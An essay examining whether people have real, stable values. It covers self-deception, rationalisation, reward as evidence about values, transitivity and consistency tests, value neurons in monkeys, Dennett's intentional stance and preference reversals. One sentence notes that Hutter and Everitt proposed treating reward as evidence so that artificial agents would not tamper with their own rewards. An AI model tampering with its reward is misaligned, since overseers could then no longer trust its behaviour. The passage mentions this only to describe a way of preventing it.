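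Self-deception makes it harder to judge people by what they say about themselves. If von Hippel and Trivers are right, Ben may sincerely believe that he would never cheat a partner, show no sign of lying, and still cheat when he gets the chance. The better people are at persuading themselves, the less Anna can learn from how sincere they seem, and the more she needs to know about their past behaviour.

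Persuasion and reassurance can also work together. Altay and Mercier think rationalisations affect what people do because others hold them to account. Ben's only reason for telling Anna that he values honesty may be that it makes him look good. Once he has said so, she and everyone she talks to can compare his conduct with his words, and cheating her would damage his reputation more than if he had said nothing. He may then become fairly honest, although he was flattering himself when he said it.

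### The dog walker's fear

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020) argue in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy* that people rationalise largely because it makes them predictable and therefore attractive as partners. They reach this view through two objections to Cushman.

The first concerns a woman who walks her dog along the road instead of the river, for a mixture of reasons she is only partly aware of. She decides she must be afraid of the river, and so becomes afraid of it. But whatever steered her away before is still there, and her new fear adds to it. Suppose instinct pushes her away with a strength of 2 and she starts with no fear. If she attributes the whole push to fear, she acquires a fear of 2. On the next walk, instinct and fear together push with a strength of 4, so she concludes that her fear must be 4. After ten walks her fear is 20, even though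 the river is no more dangerous than before.

This would happen only if she could feel how strongly something was pushing her. If she merely notices that she took the road again, a moderate fear already explains it, so she learns very little from one more walk and her fear would grow much more slowly. But she would still be counting the same instinct as fresh evidence on every walk, and Cushman needs to explain what stops her.

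Their second objection is that people sometimes make their factual beliefs less accurate to fit their values. In an earlier study by the same three researchers, participants thought a child left alone was in more danger if the parent had gone to meet a lover than if the parent had gone to work, although the child's circumstances were identical. Stanford and colleagues also cite an experiment by Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto, in which arguments that changed people's moral view of the death penalty also changed their view of how well it deters crime.

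Beliefs and values that agree with each other make a person easier to predict, even if some of the beliefs are false. Suppose a friend wants to know whether the dog walker would like to go boating. He can't tell just from knowing that she usually takes the road, but he can if she has told him that she is afraid of the river and really has become afraid of it. Ascribing preferences was useful for the same reason in Robalino and Robson's model, where it let players predict choices in games they had never played.

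Stanford and colleagues don't show that people who rationalise are more predictable, or that others prefer them as partners. Being predictable is also not always an advantage. For example, Alice would not want Bob to know what she values while they are playing poker. If Stanford and colleagues are right, people should be keener to explain themselves to friends and coworkers than to rivals.

### Living up to a self-description

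The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think people often change to fit the descriptions they give of themselves. McGeer argues that saying what one believes or wants is partly a commitment to behave accordingly. A woman who tells her friends she is a vegetarian gives them grounds to complain if they see her eating bacon, and gives herself a reason to refuse it. McGeer thinks people know their own minds better than onlookers do partly because they can make what they say about themselves true.

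Zawidzki calls the wider process mindshaping. He argues that people can understand each other largely because they have already made each other easier to understand, by imitating, teaching, enforcing norms and living up to the stories they tell about themselves. In Bostock's explanation, by contrast, people's models of themselves come from their models of others. If Zawidzki is right, these models work as well as they do because people try to behave as the models describe.

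The philosopher Richard Moran makes a related point that applies even when no one is listening. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he distinguishes between finding out what one's attitude is and making up one's mind. Suppose someone asks a man whether he wants children. He could review the evidence about himself, such as how he behaves around his nephews. More often he will think about what having children would be like and whether it would be worth it, and his answer will be the conclusion he reaches. Moran calls this kind of statement an avowal. If the man had no settled wish beforehand, his answer isn't a false report, because he was making up his mind rather than describing a wish he already had.

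This limits what evidence of constructed preferences can show. If a woman forms her view of tuition fees while answering a questionnaire, she may have been making up her mind, as she was asked to. But she can't decide why she did something yesterday. If she took a jar of jam because it was at eye level, deciding today that she took it for its taste won't make that true. Decisions don't always settle future behaviour either. A smoker can sincerely conclude that he values his health more than cigarettes and still light one an hour later.

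### The shopper's jam again

Persuasion explains why people overrate their intelligence or honesty better than it explains why the shopper tells her husband that she prefers the taste of a jam. She isn't trying to get anything from him, and liking one jam more than another doesn't make her look better. Altay and Mercier could say that she wants to look like someone who has reasons for what she does. This is plausible, since "I don't know, it was there" sounds a little foolish. But if any reason would help her reputation, the theory no longer predicts which reasons people will invent. Kurzban might say instead that a press secretary who answers questions all day will answer a trivial one too. In that case, her explanation is a by-product of a system that exists for more important occasions, and people should invent reasons less readily when less is at stake.

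Predictability explains the jam more easily, because her husband sometimes does the shopping. It also explains why people volunteer unflattering things about themselves, such as hating parties or being hopeless in the mornings, because friends who know this can plan around it.

But her answer is useful to her husband only if it comes true. Suppose the shop moves that brand to the bottom shelf. If she keeps taking whatever is at eye level, she has misled him, and he would have predicted her better by ignoring her answer. If she now bends down to look for the brand because she thinks of herself as someone who likes it, her explanation has made her more predictable, although it was false when she gave it. So predictability, unlike persuasion, requires people to come to resemble their descriptions of themselves over time, even descriptions that began as inventions.

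To test this, researchers could ask people what they value, have a randomly chosen half tell a friend their answers, and check months later which group's behaviour fits its answers better. The persuasion experiments were far too short to reveal such an effect, and the Munich sessions lasted only about an hour. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters about the facts again on the second day and found that about 80% of the gap measured just after the debates remained. But these beliefs concerned matters such as survey results, and nobody was holding the debaters to them.

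## The view that the brain treats values as facts to be learned from reward

The shopper who says she prefers the taste of her jam knows how it tasted to her, which is evidence her husband lacks. In *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed that people use such evidence to work out what they value. On their view, the brain models the world as though it contained "my values", whether or not such values exist. It treats reward, roughly the brain signals that make things feel good or bad, as evidence about those values, much as it treats sight as evidence about objects.

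The proposal starts from a distinction between learning and learning about something. The dog could learn from the poker to bark less without forming any beliefs about pokers. But a woman who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer" is reporting that she had a false belief about her own values. Wentworth and Lorell treat the fact that such sentences make sense as strong evidence that people have something like beliefs about values. This inference seems a little hasty because, as one commenter pointed out, people also say "I used to care deeply about that", which reports a change in their values rather than a mistake about them.

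If people do learn about their values, they need evidence, and facts about how the world is don't by themselves show how it ought to be (the is-ought gap). It is also puzzling that reward seems to shape what people care about, yet people don't simply value the reward signal. Wentworth and Lorell solve both puzzles by treating reward as evidence about values. Someone who treats it that way has no reason to fake it, just as someone who wants to know how warm a room is has no reason to hold a match to the thermometer. Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had already proposed an idealised version of this for artificial agents, mainly to stop them from tampering with their own rewards.

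### Eating ant larvae

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the idea with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A woman tries them without knowing what they are, enjoys them and concludes that she values them. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She pictures them squirming in her mouth, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how much she values them. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy. She feels nothing in particular, but she already believes that she values health, so she raises her estimate insofar as she trusts that person.

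Finally, she reflects that she has a built-in aversion to putting insects in her mouth, so she would have felt disgusted whatever her values were. She therefore gives the disgust less weight and moves partway back to her earlier opinion, though she may still feel disgusted.

Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". Lorell gives the example of a pavement that could be wet from rain or from a sprinkler that comes on at random. If we learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely, because the pavement would have been wet even without rain.

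The same thing happens to the woman's disgust in a small calculation with made-up numbers. Suppose that she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that eating escamoles goes against her values, and a 20% chance that she has a built-in aversion to insects. Each cause, if present, produces disgust 80% of the time, independently of the other, and nothing else produces it. If both are present, the chance of disgust is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Before she knows whether she has the aversion,

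$$P(\text{disgust} \mid \text{against her values}) = 0.2 \times 0.96 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.832$$

$$P(\text{disgust} \mid \text{not against them}) = 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$$

so when she feels disgusted, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{against her values} \mid \text{disgust}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.832}{0.3 \times 0.832 + 0.7 \times 0.16} = 0.69.$$

Once she is certain that she has the aversion, this becomes

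$$P(\text{against her values} \mid \text{disgust, aversion}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.96}{0.3 \times 0.96 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = 0.34.$$

Her disgust raised her estimate from 0.30 to 0.69, and remembering the aversion lowers it almost back to 0.30. It stays slightly higher because disgust is a little more likely with two causes than with one.

The calculation assumes that the woman's aversion is separate from her values. One commenter asked how anyone knows that their hard-coded reactions aren't values. If avoiding insects is one of her values, learning that she has the aversion should make her more confident that escamoles go against her values, but the calculation made her less confident. People also have a built-in liking for rich food, so she could discount her enjoyment of the first mouthful too, yet in the story she discounts only the disgust. She must already have some idea of which built-in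 reactions reflect her values, and she can't have got it from the reactions alone, just as an onlooker couldn't infer her values from her behaviour alone.

A commenter called Johannes raised the harder case of a sadist who enjoys hurting people but avoids doing it. Johannes suggested that hurting people might still be one of the sadist's values, which he trades off against others. Lorell replied that this wasn't the idea, because once the sadist is fairly sure that he is wired to enjoy other people's pain, his enjoyment is weaker evidence that he values it. If Johannes is right, the sadist gives up something he values every time he restrains himself, whereas on Lorell's reading he may be giving up only a pleasant feeling.

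### Gliders, apples and Harry Potter

One objection is that desires may drift without converging on any fact. Wentworth and Lorell responded the day after publishing, clarifying that people reason as though real values exist, and that whether such values do exist is a separate question.

They compare this to a reasoner that can't help believing it lives in the Game of Life, a computer simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. The cells form patterns such as "gliders", which travel across the grid. The reasoner's only input actually comes from a webcam in somebody's flat. It would keep trying to work out where the gliders were and revise its estimates whenever the picture changed, although the flat contains no gliders. People might be similarly mistaken about their values. The analogy answers the objection, but at this point the theory is compatible with people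 being wrong about everything they think they value.

Their other, more hopeful analogy compares rewards to a television screen and values to what people see on it. If the screen shows a computer-generated video of an apple, there is no real apple, but a viewer can still predict that a spot on it will be there in a minute, and can notice a scratch she had missed. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell develop this idea with an invented object they call a squirgle, which is "a thing" to the extent that a viewer can describe many images compactly as pictures of one object. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, because readers can know and discover facts about him, and anyone who refused to use the concept would struggle to predict the books.

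Suppose a woman feels good after dinner with two friends, bad at a packed concert, good on a walk with her sister and bad at an office party. "She likes company and dislikes crowds" summarises all four feelings and predicts how she will feel at a wedding with 300 guests. If such summaries work for many of her rewards, she has values in this sense, even if no part of her brain contains the summaries. Wentworth and Lorell offer no measurements, and they grant that people's rewards might show no such pattern, in which case people would have no values in this sense and the sceptic would be right.

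This view explains why a person would find values in herself without assuming, as Bostock's account does, that the method evolved for predicting rivals. Her brain has a stream of signals to predict, and a simple way to do so is to assume that some stable values lie behind them. The side module in Alexander's robot did something similar when it summarised the laser's behaviour as a hatred of blue. One reader took *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* to mean that values are likewise descriptions people invent afterwards to make sense of their behaviour, but a reply rejected this reading. On this account, values summarise rewards and also help to produce behaviour, because a person chooses by maximising expected utility, averaging over her uncertainty about what she values.

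On this view, people again literally maximise expected utility, which the Allais choices count against. But this was offered in the reply only as a rough picture, and people could learn about their values from reward even if they didn't maximise expected utility when choosing.

### Discovering a value or changing one

The most persistent critic in the discussion of the first essay rejected the idea that people discover their values. When something he expected to be excellent disappoints him, he said, he learns about the thing and not about his values. He compared asking whether he always liked escamoles, even before he had eaten any, to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody hears it. He said that if a teenager is devoted to a cause and later finds her devotion embarrassing, her values have changed, and he saw no need for a deeper value that stayed the same.

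He seems right about the first taste of escamoles, since the woman lacked information about the dish. Another commenter tried to defend the idea by distinguishing a person's values from the way she forms them. Nobody has a value for escamoles in particular before eating them, but a person may form tastes in a way that would lead her to like them in almost any normal circumstances, perhaps because she already likes that sort of flavour and texture. In that case, she did have something to discover.

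*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* accepts that values sometimes change, and uses the television analogy to distinguish this from a change in beliefs about them. If the screen shows one squirgle early on and a different one later, the squirgle has changed, but if the viewer notices a feathery patch that was there all along, only her beliefs have. Ageing and pregnancy count as real changes in values because they alter the reward signals over a long period. By contrast, a man who thinks he values power may find, when he has to hurt someone to get it, that he is much more squeamish than he expected. If he would have been just as squeamish at any earlier time, he was wrong about how much he valued power.

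That condition is hard to check because the man has only his memory of what he used to feel, whereas a viewer can replay the video and look for the patch. The critic complained that people have a persistent illusion that they have always been the way they are today. Someone under that illusion would report a discovery whether or not he had made one.

It can also be unclear whether someone's values have changed. Rats usually dislike very salty water, but crave it when their bodies run short of salt. A reader objected that it would be misleading to call this a change in values, since it is better to think of the rat as valuing a healthy balance of salt all along. The reply was that values change only when two sets of values summarise the rewards better than one. This accounts for the rat, but one could treat pregnancy in the same way and say that the new mother always valued caring for any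 child she might have. Whether her values changed then depends on which summary is shorter, and Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that the length of a description depends on the language it is written in.

### Which rewards are errors

Wentworth and Lorell think that people, knowing that drugs interfere with reward, treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal rather than as evidence that they have acquired new values. Similarly, when half of a television screen goes blue, viewers conclude that the set is broken, not that half of the object being shown has turned into a blue square.

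A commenter replied that nothing determines which signals are faults. Someone who suspects that a television is showing an apple wrongly can check the real apple, if there is one, but with values there is nothing else to check. Suppose a woman loves singing but finds it meaningless whenever she is ill. She could say that illness distorts her feelings about singing, or that what she values is singing while healthy, and both descriptions fit everything she ever feels. People also sincerely disagree about the experience machine, an imaginary device that would give its user a wonderful life made up entirely of illusions. Some are horrified because they care about the real world, while others see nothing to object to as long as they wouldn't remember plugging themselves in.

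The reply is that values are like the temperature of a gas. In a simple model, the temperature determines how widely the particles' speeds vary, but even someone who knew every particle's speed would remain slightly unsure of the temperature. Scientists still find temperature useful. If two people with similar rewards disagree about the experience machine, their starting assumptions, which their brains somehow contain, must differ.

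The comparison shows that a quantity can be useful even if no data would determine it exactly. But the uncertainty about the temperature is tiny, and two physicists with different starting assumptions would get almost the same number, whereas the two people arguing about the machine reach opposite conclusions on an important question. If their starting assumptions settle that question, then they are not learning what they value from reward, at least in this case.

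Another reader imagined someone who loses all feelings of reward and gets a device that lets her program new ones. She would probably use her beliefs about what she values to restore many of the old ones, so she would be creating evidence to fit her conclusions. The reply compares her to an engineer who rebuilds a lost database from a temporary copy, and holds that her case is unusual and the database is still normally the authoritative record. But the reader had noted that people do this in real life when they try to make the things they value more rewarding. For example, a man who plays his favourite music on every run until he looks forward to running is creating evidence for a conclusion he chose in advance.

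### Byrnes's Active Self

The physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives a different explanation in a 2024 series of posts on intuitive self-models. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story about the robot, reviewed the series in *Practically-A-Book Review* and described it as a predictive processing account, in which the brain works largely by predicting its inputs. The brain can also model itself this way, and the self that people find when they look inward is a simplified picture of what their brain is doing.

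Byrnes calls the central figure in this picture the Active Self. According to *The Active Self*, nearly all of his readers have one in their self-model, but people with dissociative identity disorder have more than one, and it disappears for people who undergo what meditators call awakening. People think of the Active Self's wants as the point where an explanation stops, and a person may feel that an explanation of what caused her to want something threatens her free will.

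A comment on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* that draws on the series describes how people come to see themselves as wanting something. A person can find a thing appealing and, separately, find the idea of herself pursuing it appealing. Usually both are true, and she says "I want this". When the thing appeals to her but the idea of pursuing it doesn't, she calls it an urge. For example, at seven in the morning her head feels wonderful on the pillow, but she dislikes the idea of herself lying in bed while others are at work, so she says that she wants to get up and is struggling against laziness.

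Some drug users say that a drug is hacking their brain, while others say that they love it and plan how to get more. The comment attributes the difference to how each user feels about the idea of himself taking the drug, which may depend on the people around him. A user who dislikes that idea will experience the craving as an intrusion, and will then find it natural to call the reward unreliable.

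The comment adds the case of someone who takes an allergy pill that makes her drowsy. At first she resents the drowsiness as an effect of the pill. Later she says to hell with work, she's tired and she is going to bed. The pill explains her tiredness as well as it did an hour earlier, so if she were explaining feelings away as in the escamoles example, she should still be discounting this one. Instead she has adopted it as what she wants.

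A reply defending the theory called most of this compatible with it. If a thing and the idea of oneself pursuing it produce different rewards, a brain that learns from reward will assign them different values. Wentworth later conceded more in *The Ambiguity Of “Human Values” Is A Feature, Not A Bug* (2025), where he calls "human values" essentially a placeholder for something he can't yet define and says that Byrnes has made "pretty compelling arguments" that his account isn't fully right.

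Picturing oneself differently doesn't necessarily change one's motivations. In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes warns against expecting strange self-models to produce strange motivations, as people do when they imagine that hypnosis is a form of mind control. He thinks people act from their motivations whatever self-model they have. The idea of oneself as an early riser affects behaviour because the idea is itself attractive, and it has to compete with the desire to stay in bed.

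### A gambler who changes her mind

Consider a woman who has loved slot machines for years and decides at forty that she doesn't really value gambling.

If she treats reward as evidence, she should need new evidence to conclude that she never valued gambling as much as she thought. She might learn, for example, that the machines' designers arrange near misses because these excite almost everyone. The thrill would be as strong as before, but she would attribute more of it to the design and less to her own values. If the thrill instead faded gradually over ten years, she should say that her values had changed.

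The critic who compared people to wine would expect her values to have changed in both cases, and would think she is wrong about her past when she says "I never really valued it." Her old diaries may not settle this, because an entry that says "I love this" could accurately report what she valued or express a false belief about it. Entries about how she felt at the time would be more useful. If she already felt empty on the way home at twenty-five, she has some reason to call her new opinion a discovery.

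For Byrnes, the most important factor is whether she likes the idea of herself as a gambler. Suppose she marries into a family that looks down on gambling. The machines thrill her as much as ever and she learns nothing new about them, but she begins to feel ashamed and to describe gambling as something that comes over her. Wentworth and Lorell could answer that shame is a negative reward and therefore also evidence. But her wish for the family's approval is an obvious cause of the shame, separate from how she feels about gambling, so she should explain the shame away, as the other woman explained away her disgust.

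Researchers could test these views by telling gamblers that their thrill comes from the design of the machines and their shame from wanting to be liked. If people treat their feelings as evidence about their values, the gamblers should discount both feelings. If Byrnes is right, gamblers who dislike the idea of themselves gambling should readily accept the explanation of the thrill but still regard the shame as their own.

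## The view that the self-model is roughly true

Bostock's puzzle depends on people being wrong about themselves. If they mostly do have values and act on them, a woman who says she loves her garden is just describing herself, and there is little error to explain. The Allais choices show that many people violate independence, but this doesn't rule out their having values, because someone can violate independence and still have an orderly ranking of what she wants. Violations of transitivity would be more serious. A woman who preferred tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea would have no ranking of the three drinks, so no utility function defined on drinks could describe her.

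### Preferences that seem to go in circles

In 1969 Amos Tversky reported that he could get people to show circular preferences. In a modern version of his gambles, the first offers a 7 in 24 chance of 28 dollars. Each of the next four offers a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of 22.40 dollars. The chances in neighbouring gambles look almost equal, so someone comparing them may choose the larger prize. When she compares the first gamble with the last, the difference in the chances is hard to ignore, so she may choose the better chance. If she does both, she prefers each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

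People don't always make the same choice when offered the same pair of options again. Tversky therefore said that a person preferred one gamble to another if she picked it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that this rule can make preferences look circular when they aren't. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and always picks the place nearer to that day's building.

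| Day | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

A person can have a clear ranking of places every day and still have circular preferences by Tversky's rule. This happens if her ranking changes from day to day so that, two times out of three, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre.

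Regenwetter and colleagues instead ask whether any mixture of rankings could have produced a person's choices. Suppose someone picks X over Y 90% of the time, and Y over Z 90% of the time. If she always has some ranking in mind, both preferences must hold together at least 80% of the time, and whenever they do, she also prefers X to Z. She must therefore pick X over Z at least 80% of the time. In general,

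$$P(X \text{ over } Y) + P(Y \text{ over } Z) - P(X \text{ over } Z) \le 1.$$

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the highest value allowed. For someone who picked X over Z only 70% of the time, it would be 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, and no mixture of rankings could explain her choices, even though they would satisfy Tversky's rule.

Few people fail this test. Regenwetter and colleagues applied it to 107 sets of earlier data that pooled the choices of many people. Only 12 sets broke the limit, four of them significantly, which is about what chance would produce. Tversky had picked eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to circular choices, and just one of the eight clearly failed. In a new experiment, 18 unscreened students chose 20 times between every pair of gambles in each of three sets, two with cash prizes and one with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks.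 One student failed on both cash sets, and nobody failed on the third set. The test was reasonably sensitive, detecting 77% of simulated people whose choice probabilities lay outside the limit.

*Risky decision making* also reports that recent studies failed to reproduce Tversky's circular pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* reviewed six replications and found that many people's majority choices did go in circles. A model of how they compared prizes and chances could predict these circles. A majority circle alone proves little, as the adviser shows, but a model that predicts it gives some reason to take it seriously. Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) criticises the assumption that a person draws a fresh ranking at random for every choice. Regenwetter and colleagues concede that a mixture containing circular preferences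 might fit the same data.

Even if this defence of transitivity is right, it works by allowing a person's ranking to change from one choice to the next. This is harmless for the adviser, because she always wants a short walk and only her location changes. But the students were sitting at a computer, and it isn't obvious what could have changed for them.

One possibility is that people have lasting values but choose inconsistently because they don't always think of the same things. The forum essay *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes decision field theory, in which a person considers one possible consequence after another and her leaning towards each option builds up until one passes a threshold. She may take one gamble if she thinks first about the prize and another if she thinks first about the chance of losing. The essay notes that the early version of this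 theory assumes each outcome is always worth the same to her.

### How closely choices fit one utility function

Researchers can also measure how closely a person's choices fit a single, unchanging ranking. Choi, Kariv and colleagues did this with 1,182 Dutch adults in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between a blue account and a red one by picking a position on a straight line. The computer then chose one account at random, with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. The line changed from round to round, so an extra blue point sometimes meant giving up few red points and sometimes many.

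Suppose the first line runs from 100 blue points to 50 red ones, and a woman picks 20 blue and 40 red. The second line runs from 50 blue to 100 red, and she picks 40 blue and 20 red. Her second choice would have used only 80% of her budget on the first line, because

$$\frac{40}{100} + \frac{20}{50} = 0.8.$$

In the first round she chose 20 blue and 40 red, although she could have afforded 40 blue and 20 red with some of her budget left over. In the second round she turned down 20 blue and 40 red, although it would have used only 80% of her budget. No utility function that always gives more points a higher score could lead her to make both choices.

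Choi and colleagues measured such contradictions with an index devised by the economist Sydney Afriat. To calculate it, all the budgets are cut by the same proportion, just enough to remove every contradiction, and the score is the fraction that remains. In the example, with both budgets cut to 80%, neither rejected option would have left her anything to spare, so her score is 0.8. Across 25 rounds, a contradiction can also run through a chain of several choices. A score of 1 means that the person's choices contain no contradictions, and Afriat proved that some utility function then fits all of them.

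The test excludes the function that scores 1 for whatever a person does, because it only allows functions of the points in the two accounts. People can therefore fail it, and those who choose at random do. According to Choi and colleagues, 25,000 simulated people who picked random positions on the lines scored 0.659 on average, whereas the real participants averaged 0.881. Nearly 23% of participants had no contradictions, and 45% scored above 0.95, a threshold that some economists treat as close enough to maximising. More than half scored above 0.925, compared with about 5% of the simulated people.

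A high score doesn't always mean that someone chose sensibly. A man who always puts every point in the blue account scores exactly 1. But both accounts are equally likely to count, so whenever the line offers more red points than blue, he could get more points with the same chance of winning by choosing red. Choi and colleagues found that 29 participants almost always chose the same end of the line. To catch mistakes like this, they added a mirror image of each person's 25 choices, with the two accounts swapped, and the average score fell to 0.733. Adding choices can never raise a score, so this figure shouldn't be compared with the 0.659 for random choices. But the fall does show that many participants' choices were less sensible than their original scores suggested.

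The test is also weaker than expected utility theory, because it requires a ranking of the options but not independence. Someone who answers A and D in the Allais problem could therefore still score 1. Participants also made all 25 choices on the same task, so a person could score well by inventing a simple rule in the first round and sticking to it.

The scores do seem to be related to people's lives outside the experiment. Households in which the person who managed the money scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other differences. Choi and colleagues treat consistency as an ability that some people have more of than others. Consistency therefore does not easily explain the self-model, because people with low scores presumably think they have values as much as anybody else does.

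Defenders of utility functions often point to markets as well. One reader of the essay on decision field theory argued that economists predict behaviour quite well by assuming that buyers are roughly rational, for example that people will buy less of something if its price rises. However, the economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that random buyers would do this too. If a shopper spends a random share of 100 pounds on coffee, she will spend 50 pounds on average, which buys ten packets at 5 pounds each but only five at 10 pounds. Choi and colleagues' evidence is stronger than the market evidence because it includes a comparison with simulated people.

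### Why evolution might produce utility functions

Robson's model with Robalino explained why it would be useful to recognise other people's preferences. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, had earlier asked why anyone would have preferences at all. His companion survey, *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, describes evolution as a principal and the individual as its agent, terms economists also use for a firm's owner and manager. An owner who can't foresee each day's events does better to give the manager an incentive than to write instructions for every case. If the same situations recurred for thousands of generations, natural selection could build a fixed response to each, as the programmers did for Alexander's robot. When conditions change too fast for that, a creature does better if it likes what was good for its ancestors and finds out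 for itself how to get it.

This raises the question of why people care about food and warmth and not simply about having descendants. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, answer that nobody has enough children to learn from. Suppose that option A leads to two offspring with a probability of 2/3 and otherwise to one, while for option B the probabilities are the other way round. A creature tries each option once and sticks with whichever gave it more offspring, choosing at random if they gave the same number. The probability that it settles on A is

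$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}\right) = \frac{2}{3},$$

so it gets stuck with the worse option a third of the time. A creature born with a liking for A never makes this mistake, because the liking reflects the experience of a great many ancestors.

If this is right, human ancestors needed something like values to cope with novelty, which would make the self-model less of an illusion than Bostock supposes. But the argument supports only part of the self-model. In Robson's 2001 model, the creature follows a rule of thumb that uses its utility function but no beliefs about probabilities, so it has something like desires without the beliefs that people also ascribe to themselves. Robson also shows that any rule that copes equally well with every environment must implicitly contain this utility function. This result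 describes the creature's behaviour, and the creature need not have any inner scores. Vromen (2003) objects in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson overlooks ideas from other evolutionary work that would lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

Robson and Robalino think the scores are real. They argue that utility is measurable brain activity that drives choice. They expect the scores to adapt to circumstances because nerve cells are noisy. This adaptation would explain why people get used to being richer and stop enjoying it. A person would then have utilities, but the same income could be worth less to her after a few years, so the account fits a self-model of desires better than one of stable values.

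### Neurons that respond to the value of juice

The best-known evidence for such activity comes from a 2006 study by the neuroscientists Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad. They recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. By varying the amounts, they could work out how many drops of one juice a monkey valued as much as one drop of the other. Some neurons fired more as the value of one particular juice on offer rose, whichever juice the monkey chose. Others tracked the value of the chosen juice. If a monkey valued one drop of grape juice as much as three drops of apple juice, these neurons responded about equally when it chose either. Neither group's firing depended on which side of the screen an offer appeared on or which way the monkey had to move its eyes.

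This looks very much like a brain scoring its options. If human brains do the same, then a woman who says she took the grape juice because she likes it better may be reporting something that really happened in her head.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv disputed this interpretation in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)* (2021). They argue that an animal can choose well without calculating the value of anything, for instance by learning directly which action to take or by comparing options one feature at a time. A monkey that followed the rule "take grape unless there is more than three times as much apple" would make the same choices as one that assigned a value to each juice. Hayden and Niv also point out that many other things vary with value. An animal pays more attention to a big offer, gets more excited and prepares more vigorously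 to drink, so a neuron that tracks any of these will seem to track value.

Experiments that interfere with the brain can address part of this objection. In 2020 Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory reported that electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex could shift monkeys' choices between juices in the way one would expect if it changed the juices' values. This suggests that activity there helps to cause choices rather than merely accompanying them. It doesn't show that the activity represents value, since stimulating a neuron that directs attention to the grape juice could also make a monkey choose it. Armstrong and Mindermann's point that calling something a value signal is already an interpretation applies here too. The experiments also involve only thirsty monkeys choosing between two juices, so they are weak evidence that a woman is right to think she values her independence.

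### Dennett and the predictable dinner guest

On Daniel Dennett's view, the self-model could be true even if Hayden and Niv are right about the brain. He held that for a thing to have beliefs and desires is just for others to be able to predict its behaviour reliably by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In this method, which he called the intentional stance, the predictor works out what the thing ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its needs, then expects it to act rationally. If the predictions keep succeeding, nothing further has to be found inside the thing, so Dennett was willing to say that a chess computer wants to protect its queen.

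In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone and have never thought of them as having minds. One of them competes with a human to predict what will happen after a woman answers the phone to her husband. He is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine on the way. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian needs a vast calculation to reach the same result, and is astonished that the human managed without one. Dennett concluded that the Martian has missed a real pattern. He later made a similar point with the Game of Life, the simulation in Wentworth and Lorell's analogy. Although each cell only follows the rules, anyone who recognises gliders can predict a great deal that they couldn't work out cell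 by cell.

Dennett's view suits the claim that the self-model is roughly true because it allows patterns to be real without being perfect. We might predict that a husband will bring home wine, and he might forget it. It is enough that such predictions nearly always work, as they do countless times a day when people keep appointments, buy tickets or meet for lunch.

But many of these predictions could be made without ascribing beliefs and desires. Someone who knows only that a man comes home at six every evening can predict that his car will stop in the drive. As in Robalino and Robson's model, ascribing desires helps most in new situations, such as the dinner with the boss. It is also in new situations that Alexander's robot fails to behave as if it wanted to be rid of blue, because it never destroys the hologram projector. People who wanted to be rid of blue would presumably destroy it,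 and if so, they have beliefs and desires in Dennett's sense to a greater extent than the robot does.

Dennett's position does little to support the reasons people give for particular choices. A shopper who takes the jam at eye level may say she chose it for its taste. She has many desires, and her friends can predict most of what she does from them, but the taste may still have had no effect on her choice.

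### One person, two answers

The case against the self-model is strongest where people seem to want different things depending on how someone asks. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an example in 1971. They paired bets of roughly equal average value, as in this pair from the later literature:

- The safe bet: a 35 in 36 chance of winning 4 dollars, otherwise losing 1 dollar.
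- The long shot: an 11 in 36 chance of winning 16 dollars, otherwise losing 1.50.

Many people choose a safe bet over a long shot when they see both, but often ask more for the long shot when they have to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a woman who chooses the safe bet values it at 3.50 dollars and the long shot at 5, she prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot as much as 5 dollars, and prefers 5 dollars to the safe bet. Nearly three-quarters of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to show that careless experiments caused the effect, but in 1979 they reported finding it too.

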